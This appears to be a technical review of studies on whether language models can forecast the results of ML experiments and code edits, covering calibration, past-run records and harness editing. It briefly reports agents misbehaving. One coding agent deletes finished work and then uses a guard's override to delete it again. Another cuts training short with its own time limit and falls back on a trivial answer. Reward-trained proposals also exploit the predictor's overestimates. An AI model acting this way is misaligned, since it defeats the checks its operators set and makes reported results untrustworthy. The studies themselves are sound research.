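Each of these figures rests on about 34 ideas, so a few large changes can dominate them. For example, the pizza column alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in its task's results if the average change on that task is close to zero (2.75² is about 7.6, and the squared changes add up to about 34). A model's R² on the task depends heavily on whether it recognises the giveaway. A developer with a new task therefore can't assume that the pooled figure of 0.49 will apply to it.

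### How good is the top-ranked idea?

The √R² rule behind the last column of the first table assumes that predicted and actual changes follow bell curves and that a straight line describes their relationship. Their correlation, r, is √R² if the line slopes upwards. If an idea's prediction is z standard deviations above the average prediction, its actual effect will be, on average, r × z standard deviations above the average effect.

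The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So when a model ranks ten ideas, its prediction for the top one is about 1.54 standard deviations above average, and that idea's actual effect is about 1.54r above average, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual effects. The effect of the best idea is about 1.54 above average, so the model's choice achieves a fraction r of the best possible improvement over the average idea. This fraction is the same for any number of ideas. For Opus 5.5, r is 0.7, so its choice out of ten would be 1.08 standard deviations better than the average idea, while the best would be 1.54 better.

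The rule measures gains over the average idea, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement on the baseline. If the average idea makes the program worse, an idea that is 70% of the way from the average to the best may still be worse than the baseline.

The actual results also don't follow a bell curve, because most of the ideas barely changed the score and a few changed it a lot. The outcome of a search may therefore depend on whether the model identifies one idea like the pizza column. The 70% is an estimate from a formula, and Bansal and colleagues did not run a search to check it.

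The models probably look better in this study than they would in a real loop, where every proposal is meant to help. The study added an equal number of proposals meant to harm, which spreads the outcomes more widely and so tends to raise R². It is also easier to tell a promising idea from one its author expected to fail than to rank ten ideas that all looked promising to their author.

### Are the predicted changes too small?

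Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When they regressed predicted changes on actual changes, the slope was below 1 for every model. For Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61, so its predictions averaged about 1.2σ for ideas that gained 2σ.

But even a well-calibrated forecaster gets a slope below 1 on this line unless it is perfect, because some of the largest gains come from things nobody could have foreseen.

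A developer has the prediction first and wants to know what will follow. That calls for the opposite line, with actual changes as a function of predicted ones. The study doesn't report its slope, but the published figures are enough to calculate it. Let s_p be the standard deviation of the predicted changes and s_a that of the actual changes. The two least-squares slopes are

- predictions on outcomes: r × s_p / s_a
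- outcomes on predictions: r × s_a / s_p

Multiplying the two slopes gives r², which is R², so the second slope is R² divided by the first. For Opus 5.5, this is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts a change of 1σ, the actual change averages about 0.8σ, so its predicted changes are somewhat too large.

The same holds for the other four models. In the next table, the first column of figures comes from the study, and the other two are calculated from its published results. The typical error is the root mean square error, and always predicting "no change" would give an error of about 1σ.

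| Predictor | Average predicted change for each 1σ of actual change | Average actual change for each 1σ of predicted change | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61σ | 0.80σ | 0.73σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57σ | 0.72σ | 0.81σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56σ | 0.68σ | 0.84σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25σ | 0.72σ | 0.92σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21σ | 0.62σ | 0.96σ |

These calculations assume that both lines are fitted to the same ideas and that a straight line fits the relationship reasonably well. The typical errors also assume that the average predicted and actual changes are close to zero. Rounding in the published figures makes little difference for Opus 5.5, whose second slope lies between 0.79 and 0.82, but Kimi K3's could be from 0.58 to 0.66. With only 269 ideas, sampling error adds more uncertainty than rounding. A model's predictions may also be too small on some tasks without the pooled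 slopes showing it.

Noise from single training runs lowers the first slope, even for a forecaster who knows the true average effect of every change. It doesn't bias the second slope if the noise is unrelated to the predictions.

A developer who corrected a model's forecasts by dividing them by the published slope of 0.61 would turn a predicted gain of 1σ into 1.64σ, about twice the gain that usually follows. Multiplying by 0.8 would be closer. Bansal and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models overestimated the effects in social-science experiments, and their own results seem to fit that pattern when actual results are regressed on predictions.

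Correcting the size of the forecasts doesn't make them much more accurate. With the ideal correction, the typical error of Opus 5.5 would fall only from 0.73σ to 0.71σ, because most of its error comes from failing to predict which ideas will do well. Kimi K3's raw forecasts, with a typical error of 0.96σ, are barely closer to the true scores than a prediction of "no change" every time.

### Effort, context and authorship

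More reasoning improved the forecasts of the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. There is clear evidence that the gain isn't due to chance for GPT-6 Astra, and nearly clear evidence for Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did not improve. For a team that uses a strong model to choose which experiments to run, the extra reasoning is probably worth paying for, because it costs little compared with most training runs.

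The effect of extra context is less certain. Bansal and colleagues gave the models the text of the idea alone, then the idea with the exact code edit, and then both with a description of the data and its first 20 rows. The three strongest models did better with the code edit than without it, and only Opus 5.5 improved when it also had the information about the data. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, and only the total gain for Opus 5.5, from the idea alone to the full set of information, was clear. Zheng and colleagues found a definite benefit from a report on the data, but they used more than 18,000 pairs of programs, so the smaller study by Bansal and colleagues may have missed a similar effect.

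Predicting a result from the text of an idea only makes sense if different programmers would get similar results from that idea. As a check, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas. Their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 ideas, including 25 for which they were identical. The larger differences came from vague ideas, such as adding extra data without specifying which, and from mistakes. In one kind of mistake, the model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and fell back on a trivial answer.

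Models sometimes rate their own writing too highly, which would be a serious fault in an agent that both proposes changes and predicts their effects. Bansal and colleagues looked for this bias in the three models that had written ideas. They measured how far each prediction lay above the model's own fitted line and compared this with the other four models' results for the same idea. On average, a model's predictions for its own ideas were 0.01σ higher by this measure than the other models' predictions (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ).

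That is good evidence against a general bias towards a model's own ideas, but the test has two limitations. First, half of the ideas were meant to make results worse. A model that agreed too much with its own expectations would be too optimistic about the ideas it wrote to help and too pessimistic about those it wrote to harm, and the errors could cancel out in the average. Second, the predictors received each idea in a fresh prompt that did not name its author. An agent that has just spent an hour developing a change, and still has its own arguments in its context, may judge the change less impartially.

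All eight tasks were small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run, and none involved training a language model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) covers language-model training runs and includes a predictor trained on past runs. The predictor's skill score was 0.675 on pretraining (the first, general stage of training) and fine-tuning, but −0.311 on reinforcement learning. A negative skill score usually means a forecast did worse than a simple reference forecast. A predictor that does well on one stage of training may therefore do badly on another.

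### How much of the error could a better model remove?

No model can predict the random part of a result, so the lowest possible error is above zero. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimates that minimum and measures how close models come to it. The benchmark has eight unpublished AI research problems. A model or a human expert designs a series of single-GPU experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them. The prediction test uses 1,173 completed experiments from 120 of these series, covering four of the problems. The predictor reads the problem, the description of the next experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the earlier experiments in the series.

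The four problems use different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide the distance between the predicted and actual scores by the average change from one experiment to the next earlier in the series. If the score had been changing by an average of 0.06, a prediction that missed by 0.03 would have a scaled error of 0.5. They cap each scaled error at 2, then average within each problem and across the four. The cap keeps a few very large errors from dominating the result, but it also means that a miss of ten times the average change counts the same as a miss of twice the average change.

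For comparison, predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gives 0.561. To estimate the unavoidable error, the researchers repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. They calculated that a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211. The true minimum is probably somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the coding agent carries out the same description.

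Jaffe and Sherburn report that models have closed half the gap between the error of the last-score rule (0.608) and the unavoidable error (0.211). That puts the best forecasts' error at about 0.41, or about 40% of a typical step. Measured against the best-so-far rule, which is just as simple and more accurate, models have closed about 43% of the gap. If the true limit is above 0.211, both shares are too low.

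Models' forecasting error has fallen slowly but steadily, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. Over the past year, models have improved much faster at directing experiments, which the benchmark measures by how much computing time a model needs to match the best human expert. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Opus 5.5 needs less than half the expert's computing time. A model can therefore run a productive series of experiments while its forecasts of the individual scores remain rough.

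Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve to the errors and extended it to project that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The average error would then be about 0.25. If the error instead kept falling at its present rate of 0.05 a year, it would reach the same level in late 2029, so the date doesn't depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

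The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. The researchers fixed the curve's lower end at the unavoidable error, which assumes that models will eventually reach it and leaves only the date to estimate. They calculated the interval by resampling the series of experiments within the same four problems, so it doesn't allow for different results on other problems. It also doesn't allow for a change in the rate of progress, such as the one they found in how well models direct experiments.

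## Do records of past experiments make predictions better?

An autoresearch loop builds a record of everything it has tried. Models in the study by Foster and colleagues judged programs more accurately when they cited earlier results, but that was only a correlation. To test whether the records themselves help, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions with and without the records.

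A team can include past results in the prompt for each prediction. This takes no training, and the team can add a new result as soon as it has one. Ji and Ding's Rehearse keeps a memory of outcomes to use in this way, and some forecasters also rewrite their own instructions as results come in. Alternatively, the team can train a model on the records. This usually takes many more records, but the trained model can be small and take little compute to run.

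### Past results in the prompt

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, ran 2,653 experiments in nine research settings, using 171,862 hours of H100 GPU time. Each setting starts with a fixed model, training recipe, dataset, computing budget and scoring method. The experiments test changes that range from a different learning rate to a different architecture. Six settings involve training small language models from scratch. Two involve further training of existing models, one on mathematics and one on coding. The last involves tuning the software that runs a finished model to make it produce text faster.

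A record contains the setting, the exact change and the measured gain over the starting point. The predictor, Claude Opus 5, had to estimate the median gain that a new change would bring if someone ran it many times. It did this under three conditions:

- with no records
- with records from the same setting
- with records from other settings only

The model never received the result of the change it was predicting. When the records came from other settings, the researchers also removed records of the same change or near-duplicates of it. They don't mention doing this for records from the same setting, so some of the new changes there may closely resemble recorded ones.

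Two simple statistical methods used the same records. The nearest-neighbour method finds the past changes with the most similar descriptions and predicts their median gain. Ridge regression gives each feature of a change, such as a word in its description, a positive or negative weight, and adds up the weights to predict the gain. A penalty keeps the weights small. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured gains.

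| Setting predicted | Source of records | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbour | Ridge regression | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | Same setting | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | Same setting | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | Same setting | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Coding training | Same setting | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
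| Text-generation speed | Same setting | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| OLMo3-100M | Other settings | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| OLMo3-190M | Other settings | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 | Other settings | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Marin | Other settings | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Nanochat | Other settings | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.12 | 0.71 |

(OLMo3-100M appears twice with different figures because the two tests used different sets of changes.)

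Records from the same setting raised the mean correlation from 0.506 to 0.774, and records from other settings raised it from 0.628 to 0.729. In the same-setting tests, nearest neighbours (about 0.56) and ridge regression (about 0.60) both did better on average than Opus 5 without records. A team with a few hundred results from its own setting may therefore get better rankings from a simple statistical method than from a leading model that hasn't seen those results. These methods need enough data, though. In the coding setting, which had only 34 past results, nearest neighbours did much worse than Opus 5 without records.

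Opus 5 with records had the highest correlation in every row, presumably because it combined the measured results with what it had already learned about training models.

Records from the same setting also made the predicted gains more accurate, cutting the mean absolute error by between 30% and 90%. The largest improvement was in text-generation speed, where the error fell from 13.2 to 1.3 tokens per second. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

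Records from other settings cut the error by only 7% on average. On OLMo3-190M the error rose by 8%, from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte. Bits per byte measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. These records probably do little to reduce the error because they show which kinds of change tend to help, while the size of the effect depends more on the particular recipe. The better ranking is also uncertain in two of the five settings, OLMo3-190M and Marin, where the 95% interval for the improvement in correlation includes zero.

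### When similar experiments mislead

Muon is a recent optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. In the other pretraining settings, most changes that resembled a switch to a variant of Muon had improved the score, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted that such a switch would improve the score on Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. When Wang and colleagues ran the experiment, the score got worse by 0.036.

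The standard Nanochat recipe already uses Muon. A change with a similar description had meant something different in the other settings, but on Nanochat it could only replace one version of Muon with another. The nearest-neighbour method compares only descriptions of changes, so it couldn't take the starting recipe into account. Without any records, Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035, which was almost exactly right. Wang and colleagues don't report its prediction for this change with the records in its prompt.

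The problem went well beyond Muon. On Nanochat, both statistical methods ranked the changes slightly worse than chance, while records from the same four settings raised Opus 5's ranking score from 0.57 to 0.71.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. In earlier runs, changes to how the learning rate falls late in training improved all 15 OLMo-3 runs but only one of eight Marin runs. The Marin recipe already lowers the rate to zero, so it had little left to gain. A record is much more useful if it includes the full starting recipe as well as the change and the result.

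### Choosing which experiments to run

To test whether better rankings lead to better choices, Wang and colleagues shuffled the test changes into pools of 16 and had each method choose three to run. They measured regret, the gap between the largest gain in the pool and the largest gain among the three chosen. Records from the same setting reduced Opus 5's regret by an average of 58.2%, and records from other settings by 52.2%.

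These percentages make the benefit look larger than it is, because Opus 5 already chose fairly well without records. In the tests with records from other settings, picking at random gave an average regret of 0.0111 bits per byte. Opus 5 reduced this by 77% without records, to 0.0025, and by 89% with them, to 0.0012. The difference of 0.0013 is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the unchanged models, which ranged from 0.0034 to 0.0057, so a team running a single search could easily miss it.

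The benefit of records is clearer in the coding setting, which is also where the records came from. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, random picks fell short of the best gain by an average of 4.16 percentage points. Opus 5's picks fell short by 2.20 points without records and 0.83 with them.

Records didn't improve every choice. On Marin, regret was about the same with records from other settings (0.00079) as without them (0.00074). On OLMo3-190M, regret fell by two-thirds even though absolute error rose, because choosing three changes depends on how they are ranked, not on the size of the predicted gains. For text-generation speed, the nearest-neighbour method had a regret of 1.62 tokens per second, lower than Opus 5's 2.53 with the same records.

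The predictions themselves are cheap. Having Opus 5 score 16 changes costs about $6.30, while a typical experiment in the study costs about $127.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer search on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available and the method chose three, for a total of 24 experiments. Each method added the results of its choices to its records as it went. Opus 5's best gain was 15.8% larger when it started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% larger when it started with 244 records from other settings. These figures are averages over five searches that all drew on one pool of 231 changes, so the searches aren't independent trials.

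The comparison also doesn't count the 244 experiments that produced the starting records, about ten times the 24 in the search itself. A team would not run that many just to make one search somewhat more productive. The records are useful when a team already has them or can reuse them across many searches. The 11.6% result matters more for these cases because its records came from other projects.

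### Records compared with a stronger model

Wang and colleagues repeated the OLMo3-100M test with 13 language models. The models' correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records, and from 0.64 to 0.90 with 320 records from the same setting. The weakest model with records, Mistral-Large-3, did slightly better than the strongest without them, Opus 5.

Adding records of past experiments improved Opus 5's predictions much more than increasing its reasoning effort did. At the lowest effort setting, the records raised its correlation from 0.61 to 0.89. Switching to the highest setting without the records raised it to only 0.65.

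This result comes from the most favourable case, a setting with hundreds of records of its own. Records from other settings raised the average correlation by only 0.10, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the 13 models under that condition. The choice of model mattered a lot in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where the predictors had no such archive. It still mattered with an archive, since a correlation of 0.90 is far more useful than one of 0.64. A team that already has several hundred results from its own setting would probably do better to put them in the prompt first and then try a stronger model.

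### A model trained on half a million runs

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on past runs. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 MLE-bench tasks and the result of running each one. More than half of the programs had crashed and 7% had run out of time. The researchers kept these failures because an agent also needs predictions of which programs will fail.

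The resulting model, MLE-World, reads a program, a list of the installed software packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts what type of error will occur, if any, and the text the program will print, including error messages and training progress. It also predicts the validation score and whether the program will produce a file of answers to submit.

The test used 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, with no detected near-duplicates in the training data. A language model compared the predicted printed text with the actual text. For failed runs, it judged whether both would lead to the same repair, and for successful runs, whether the main results were within 15% of each other. Its judgments matched human labels in 96.7% of 120 cases.

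| Method | Printed text matches | Type of error correct | Score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, prompted | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Copy the record of the most similar past program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Copy the record of the program that the agent started from | 22.3% | 34.2% | 48.8% |
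| Give the most common error type and the median score for the task | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

MLE-World does better than the much larger prompted models on every measure. It also uses between 13 and 1,061 times less GPU time per prediction, partly because it writes a short answer without reasoning first. But the prompted models were not given any past results. Even copying the score from an old record was about three times as accurate as DeepSeek's predictions, so much of MLE-World's advantage in predicting scores must come from having learned what scores are normal for each task. Wang and colleagues tested a large model with relevant records in its prompt, but Ko and colleagues did not, so there is still no direct comparison between training a model on records and including them in its prompt.

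Copying does much worse than MLE-World at predicting printed text and error types. A one-line difference can determine whether a program crashes, and MLE-World has evidently learned to recognise many such differences. It identified the error type of all 161 programs with syntax errors, which are visible in the code. It was right about only 62% of the 81 programs that ran out of time or were interrupted, because running time depends on the size of the model and the data.

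Predicting a score to within 5% of the true one is too imprecise to judge most improvements. The mirror-image change lowered the road-sign program's score from 90.0% to 88.9%. By this measure, any prediction from 84.5% to 93.3% would count as correct, including a prediction of no change. The 78.1% therefore shows that MLE-World usually predicts a program's approximate score, but not how often it correctly predicts whether a small change helps.

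### Searching with predicted results

Ko and colleagues added MLE-World to AIDE, the search agent that Zheng and colleagues also modified. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote four candidate programs at each step, and the agent used the predicted results to choose one, revise it or combine several. The researchers tried five ways of doing this, with three 12-hour runs on each of the 17 tasks.

Plain AIDE did better than 45.4% of human competitors on average. The five guided versions ranged from 47.1% to 52.1%. The best of them favoured programs with high predicted scores but added a bonus when MLE-World's prediction was uncertain, so the agent sometimes ran programs whose predicted scores might have been too low. It beat plain AIDE by 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. For the other four, the advantage was less than twice the standard error and could easily be due to chance.

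In a further test, the agent ran the chosen program only if MLE-World's prediction had low confidence or was a new best score. Otherwise, it treated the prediction as a real result. It still chose its final submission by measured scores. This cut the time spent running programs from 9.9 hours per trial with plain AIDE to between 4.8 and 6.2 hours, and average performance stayed about the same or improved. The paper bases its claim of a 22% improvement on the highest result, 55.4%. But that result was only 4.1 points above the same method without skipped runs, with a standard error of 6.4.

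Skipping runs at random would achieve some of the same savings. In a separate eight-hour test, the agent did equally well when runs were skipped at random as when it used MLE-World's confidence, but it spent 5.5 hours running programs instead of 4.5.

Most of the programs in these searches were broken. In earlier eight-hour trials, 84% of plain AIDE's runs crashed, and programs that hit the time limit took up half of its running time. A predictor can help such an agent a good deal just by spotting programs that won't finish, so a stronger agent that writes fewer broken programs would probably gain less. Plain AIDE also had no access to the half-million past runs behind MLE-World, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of predicting results from the value of knowing more about these 17 tasks.

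According to Ko and colleagues, *DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) simulates single steps of a data-science project instead of a whole program. It chooses when to simulate a step based on how much computation the step would take to run. This saves time on steps that need a lot of computation, but the amount of computation alone doesn't indicate whether a prediction is likely to be wrong.

### Predicted scores as rewards

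Predictions can also replace real runs during an agent's training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many proposals and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Lin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study by Wang and colleagues, wanted to train a model to propose better ways of training language models. They estimated that running 25,600 proposals at 45 GPU-hours each would cost over $16 million.

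They used GPT-6 Sol to predict the gains instead, with 100 past results in its prompt and no further training. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to write the proposals, using the predicted gains as rewards. At three points during this training, they ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt. This took another 100 experiments in total.

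GPT-6 Sol needed the added results to keep predicting better than chance. When it kept only its original 100 records, its pairwise accuracy on new proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, below the 50% expected from guessing. With regular updates, its accuracy was still 61% at the end.

The predictor got worse because the proposals changed. Training rewards proposals with a high predicted gain, including those whose gain the predictor overestimates, so overestimated proposals become more common. To confirm that the records made the difference, Lin and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol judge the same set of proposals from late in training twice. It judged 46% of the pairs correctly when given the original records and 61% when given the updated ones.

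One change altered how much text a NanoChat model processes before each update of its weights. The original records contained nothing like it, and GPT-6 Sol predicted that it would help, but it hurt performance. When the records stayed fixed, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79%. In the version where the researchers updated the records, their first update included seven runs with the change, five of which made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol then predicted a loss, and the share fell to 8%.

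A single result can also mislead a language model, much as the Muon records misled the nearest-neighbour method. In another version, Lin and colleagues picked proposals at random for the real runs. One run tested a change that replaced part of an OLMo model's attention mechanism, and the score happened to improve by 1.43%. GPT-6 Sol started to favour this change, which eventually appeared in 53% of the proposals for new OLMo tasks. On those tasks, the change made the models worse on average. The same could happen in a loop that stores each result after a single run.

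With the regular updates, Qwen3.8-27B's proposals improved ordinary language models by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte in real training runs on new tasks. GPT-6 Sol's proposals improved them by 0.0065 without records and 0.0062 with 300 records, so records that help a model predict don't necessarily help it come up with ideas. Even after training, 39% of Qwen3.8-27B's proposals made the score worse, so they still need real tests.

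*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) introduces WMRL, a method that also trains research agents on predicted results. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a language model predicts each result, and the method uses real runs at every training step to rescale the predictions without changing their order. Rescaling alone can correct a predictor that is generally too optimistic, but not one that ranks a harmful proposal above a useful one, as happened with the fixed records.

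### Larger runs and unfamiliar settings

A laboratory would benefit most if records of small experiments could predict the results of large ones. None of these studies has shown that they can. The five pretraining settings in which Wang and colleagues tested records from elsewhere all use models with 100 to 190 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Lin and colleagues' tests included models with up to 486 million parameters, but none of their test tasks used a larger model than the training tasks from the same family. Some changes help a small model and do nothing for a large one, and nobody has measured how well a predictor would recognise these changes if it had records of only small runs.

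The evidence on unfamiliar settings is also limited. The five pretraining settings share the same ten benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues did not use pretraining records to predict reinforcement-learning results, where the predictor in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* failed.

In one test, Lin and colleagues left out every Qwen3 record, and their trained model still proposed changes that improved Qwen3 models by an average of 0.054 bits per byte. However, the Qwen3 models share their training data and benchmarks with the OLMo models that remained in the records. Ko and colleagues gave MLE-World a harder test, using three tasks they had left out of its training. Its predicted text matched the real output 53.3% of the time, below its 77.9% on familiar tasks but above DeepSeek's 42.1%.

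Even within one setting, old records may become less useful as a search goes on. Wang and colleagues measured every gain from the same starting point, including in the search with 24 experiments. In most autoresearch loops, the starting point changes whenever the agent adopts an improvement. For example, after a loop has switched to Muon, its records of gains from that switch could make another version of Muon look promising even when it would bring no further improvement.

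## Can a model foresee what a code change will fix and what it will break?

An accurate forecast of the overall score can leave out much of what a developer needs to know. If a change fixes six tasks and breaks five others, the score rises by only one task. A forecast of a small gain would be correct, but the developer would also want to know about the five broken tasks before adopting the change. A full impact assessment therefore has to identify which tasks the change would fix and which it would break.

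### An agent that predicts the effects of its own edits

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had an agent write such lists for a series of changes. The agent was improving a harness, the instructions, tools, memory and control code that make a language model an agent. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 jobs, such as setting up a web server, that an agent carries out by typing commands.

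Three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, share the work. In each round, a coding agent attempts every task twice with the current harness. A second agent reads the logs and writes a report on each task, explaining why the attempts failed or how they succeeded. A third agent, the editor, reads the reports and changes the harness. The first harness had only one tool, for running commands. Over ten rounds, or about 32 hours, the share of successful attempts rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

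For each edit, the editor records the failures that prompted it, their root cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. In the first round, for example, the coding agent had wasted time on long installations that kept hitting a five-minute limit. The editor let the agent set its own limit for each command and predicted that this would fix eight tasks. It also added eight general working rules to the instructions and predicted that these would fix 14 tasks.

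The next round of tests shows which tasks changed, and the system reverses edits whose predicted fixes don't appear. The editor's predictions therefore don't decide which edits stay in the harness, but the researchers could score them from the record.

### Nine rounds of predictions

The table gives the editor's average precision and recall over the nine rounds that had predictions to check. Precision is the share of listed tasks that changed as predicted, and recall is the share of changed tasks that were on the list. The table also gives the results that a random list of the same length would get.

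| | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 33.7% | 11.8% |
| Precision of a random list | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| Recall | 51.4% | 11.1% |
| Recall of a random list | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Tasks on the editor's list, per round (approximate) | 9 | 5 |
| Tasks that actually changed, per round (approximate) | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks in both groups, per round (approximate) | 3 | 0.6 |

According to totals in the paper's appendix, the editor issued 43 warnings over the nine rounds, of which 5 were right, and missed 40 regressions. The fix counts can be calculated from the random lists' precision and recall. A random list's precision is the share of all 89 tasks that went from failing to passing (6.5%, or 5.8 tasks), and its recall is the share of all 89 tasks that it names (10.6%, or 9.4 tasks).

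In a typical round, then, about five tasks broke and the editor flagged about five, but the two groups shared only about one task every two rounds. Over the whole campaign there were roughly 52 fixes and 45 regressions, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. Someone who had read all the editor's warnings would have known about 5 of the 45 regressions in advance. (Some of the changes in both directions must be luck, since two attempts are too few to tell a broken task from an unlucky one.)

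Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that the editor's fix predictions rest on evidence, because they are about five times as good as random lists. They call its weaker performance at predicting regressions "regression blindness". The regression lists are about twice as good as random ones, but that advantage is uncertain, because random lists with 43 warnings would contain two or three correct ones on average and five or more about one time in ten.

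The warnings' low precision is also less of a problem than their low recall, because the editor's instructions ask for tasks that "might be at risk", which is a weaker claim than saying they will break. Warnings that are right one time in eight could be useful if they included most of the tasks that broke, but these included a ninth of them.

The averages combine rounds with very different results. Precision and recall for fixes both ranged from nearly zero to nearly 100%, so good predictions in one round are little evidence of good predictions in the next. Regression predictions were consistently poor, scoring below 25% in most rounds. These results come from one campaign with one model on one benchmark, and a newer model or different tasks could give different results.

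### Why were regressions harder to predict?

Part of the difference arises because a change can fix only failing tasks and break only passing ones, and more tasks were passing. The coding agent failed roughly 23% to 30% of its attempts, equivalent to 20 to 27 tasks. The editor therefore had to find about six fixes among some 25 failing tasks, but five regressions among some 65 passing ones.

The study's random lists draw on all 89 tasks, so they are easy to beat on fixes. A random list drawn only from failing tasks would have had a precision of about 23% and a recall of about 38% for fixes. One drawn only from passing tasks would have scored about 8% on both measures for regressions. By this rough calculation, the editor did around one and a half times as well as guessing on both fixes and regressions. It may be no worse at predicting regressions than fixes, and may just have more tasks where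 a regression could occur. That doesn't make its warnings more useful to a developer, because they still miss eight regressions in nine.

Lin, Liu and colleagues observe that the editor can give reasons why an edit should help but cannot reliably name the tasks it will break. Their results support this, but they did not run an experiment to find the cause, so any explanation is conjecture.

One possible cause is the editor's instructions. They require evidence of a specific failure before every edit and tell the editor to look for patterns among the failed tasks. But they only ask it to name the tasks at risk, without requiring evidence or giving a method for finding them. The reports on successful attempts could help because they describe what each success depended on. Requiring the editor to check every edit against those reports might improve its warnings, and a team could test this easily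 by changing the instructions.

Regressions may also come from side effects that have little to do with an edit's purpose. The researchers tested this indirectly by adding each part of the final harness to the original harness separately. The new memory file raised the overall success rate by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3 and the new control code by 2.2. These gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the original harness with only the new memory file added reached 63.3%, while the complete harness reached 53.3%.

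According to the researchers, this happens because several of the parts make the agent recheck its work before finishing, and the repeated checks together use up time. Each edit looks sensible by itself, and its failure reports would not reveal the problem. To foresee the damage, the editor would have to estimate how much time each passing task had to spare and how much the existing checks already used.

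Finally, a harness edit works only by changing how another model behaves, and that model may respond unexpectedly. In the web-server task, the coding agent built a site, confirmed that it worked, and then deleted the page and emptied the repository to tidy up for grading. The editor diagnosed this correctly and added a guard against deleting finished work. But the guard had an override for legitimate resets, and the coding agent used it to delete the site. Both attempts failed in the seventh round, but both passed after the editor removed the override for finished work.

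The editor had listed this task as an expected fix in at least three earlier sets of changes. Its diagnosis was good, but it did not foresee how the coding agent would use the override. Repeating a prediction can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is, because a task that stays on the list will count as a correct prediction whenever it finally passes.

### When the damage is visible in the code

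Predictions are much more accurate when the effect of an edit follows directly from the code. *Neural Change Prediction* (Plein, Zidane and colleagues, 2026) used short Python functions averaging 13 lines. A program made small edits to them, such as changing a comparison or deleting a condition. The researchers ran the edited functions and asked a model to predict the new output for a given input.

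GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was right 33.3% of the time. After fine-tuning on examples of edits and their effects, it was right on its first attempt 84.3% of the time and within five attempts 87.1% of the time. Another copy, trained and tested on a larger collection that included edits that made the function crash or time out, reached 95.0%.

Crashes and timeouts account for nearly all of the rise. They made up about 330 of the roughly 520 test cases in the larger collection, and the model identified 99% of them. Its overall score of 95.0% therefore implies a score of about 88% on the edits that ran normally, almost the same as before. MLE-World was also good at recognising faults visible in the code, such as syntax errors.

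A model can evidently predict regressions well when the fault is in the edited lines, at least after training on similar edits. But the figures from Plein and colleagues probably overstate how well it would do on new code, because the training and test cases come from the same small set of functions. The 2,065 cases in the first trial cover only about 430 different edits, each tried on several inputs. Unless the researchers put all the cases for each edit in either the training set or the test set, the model had already seen many of the test edits with other inputs during training.

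They also left out edits that had no effect, so the model never had to decide whether an edit mattered at all, a question that comes up constantly with real changes.

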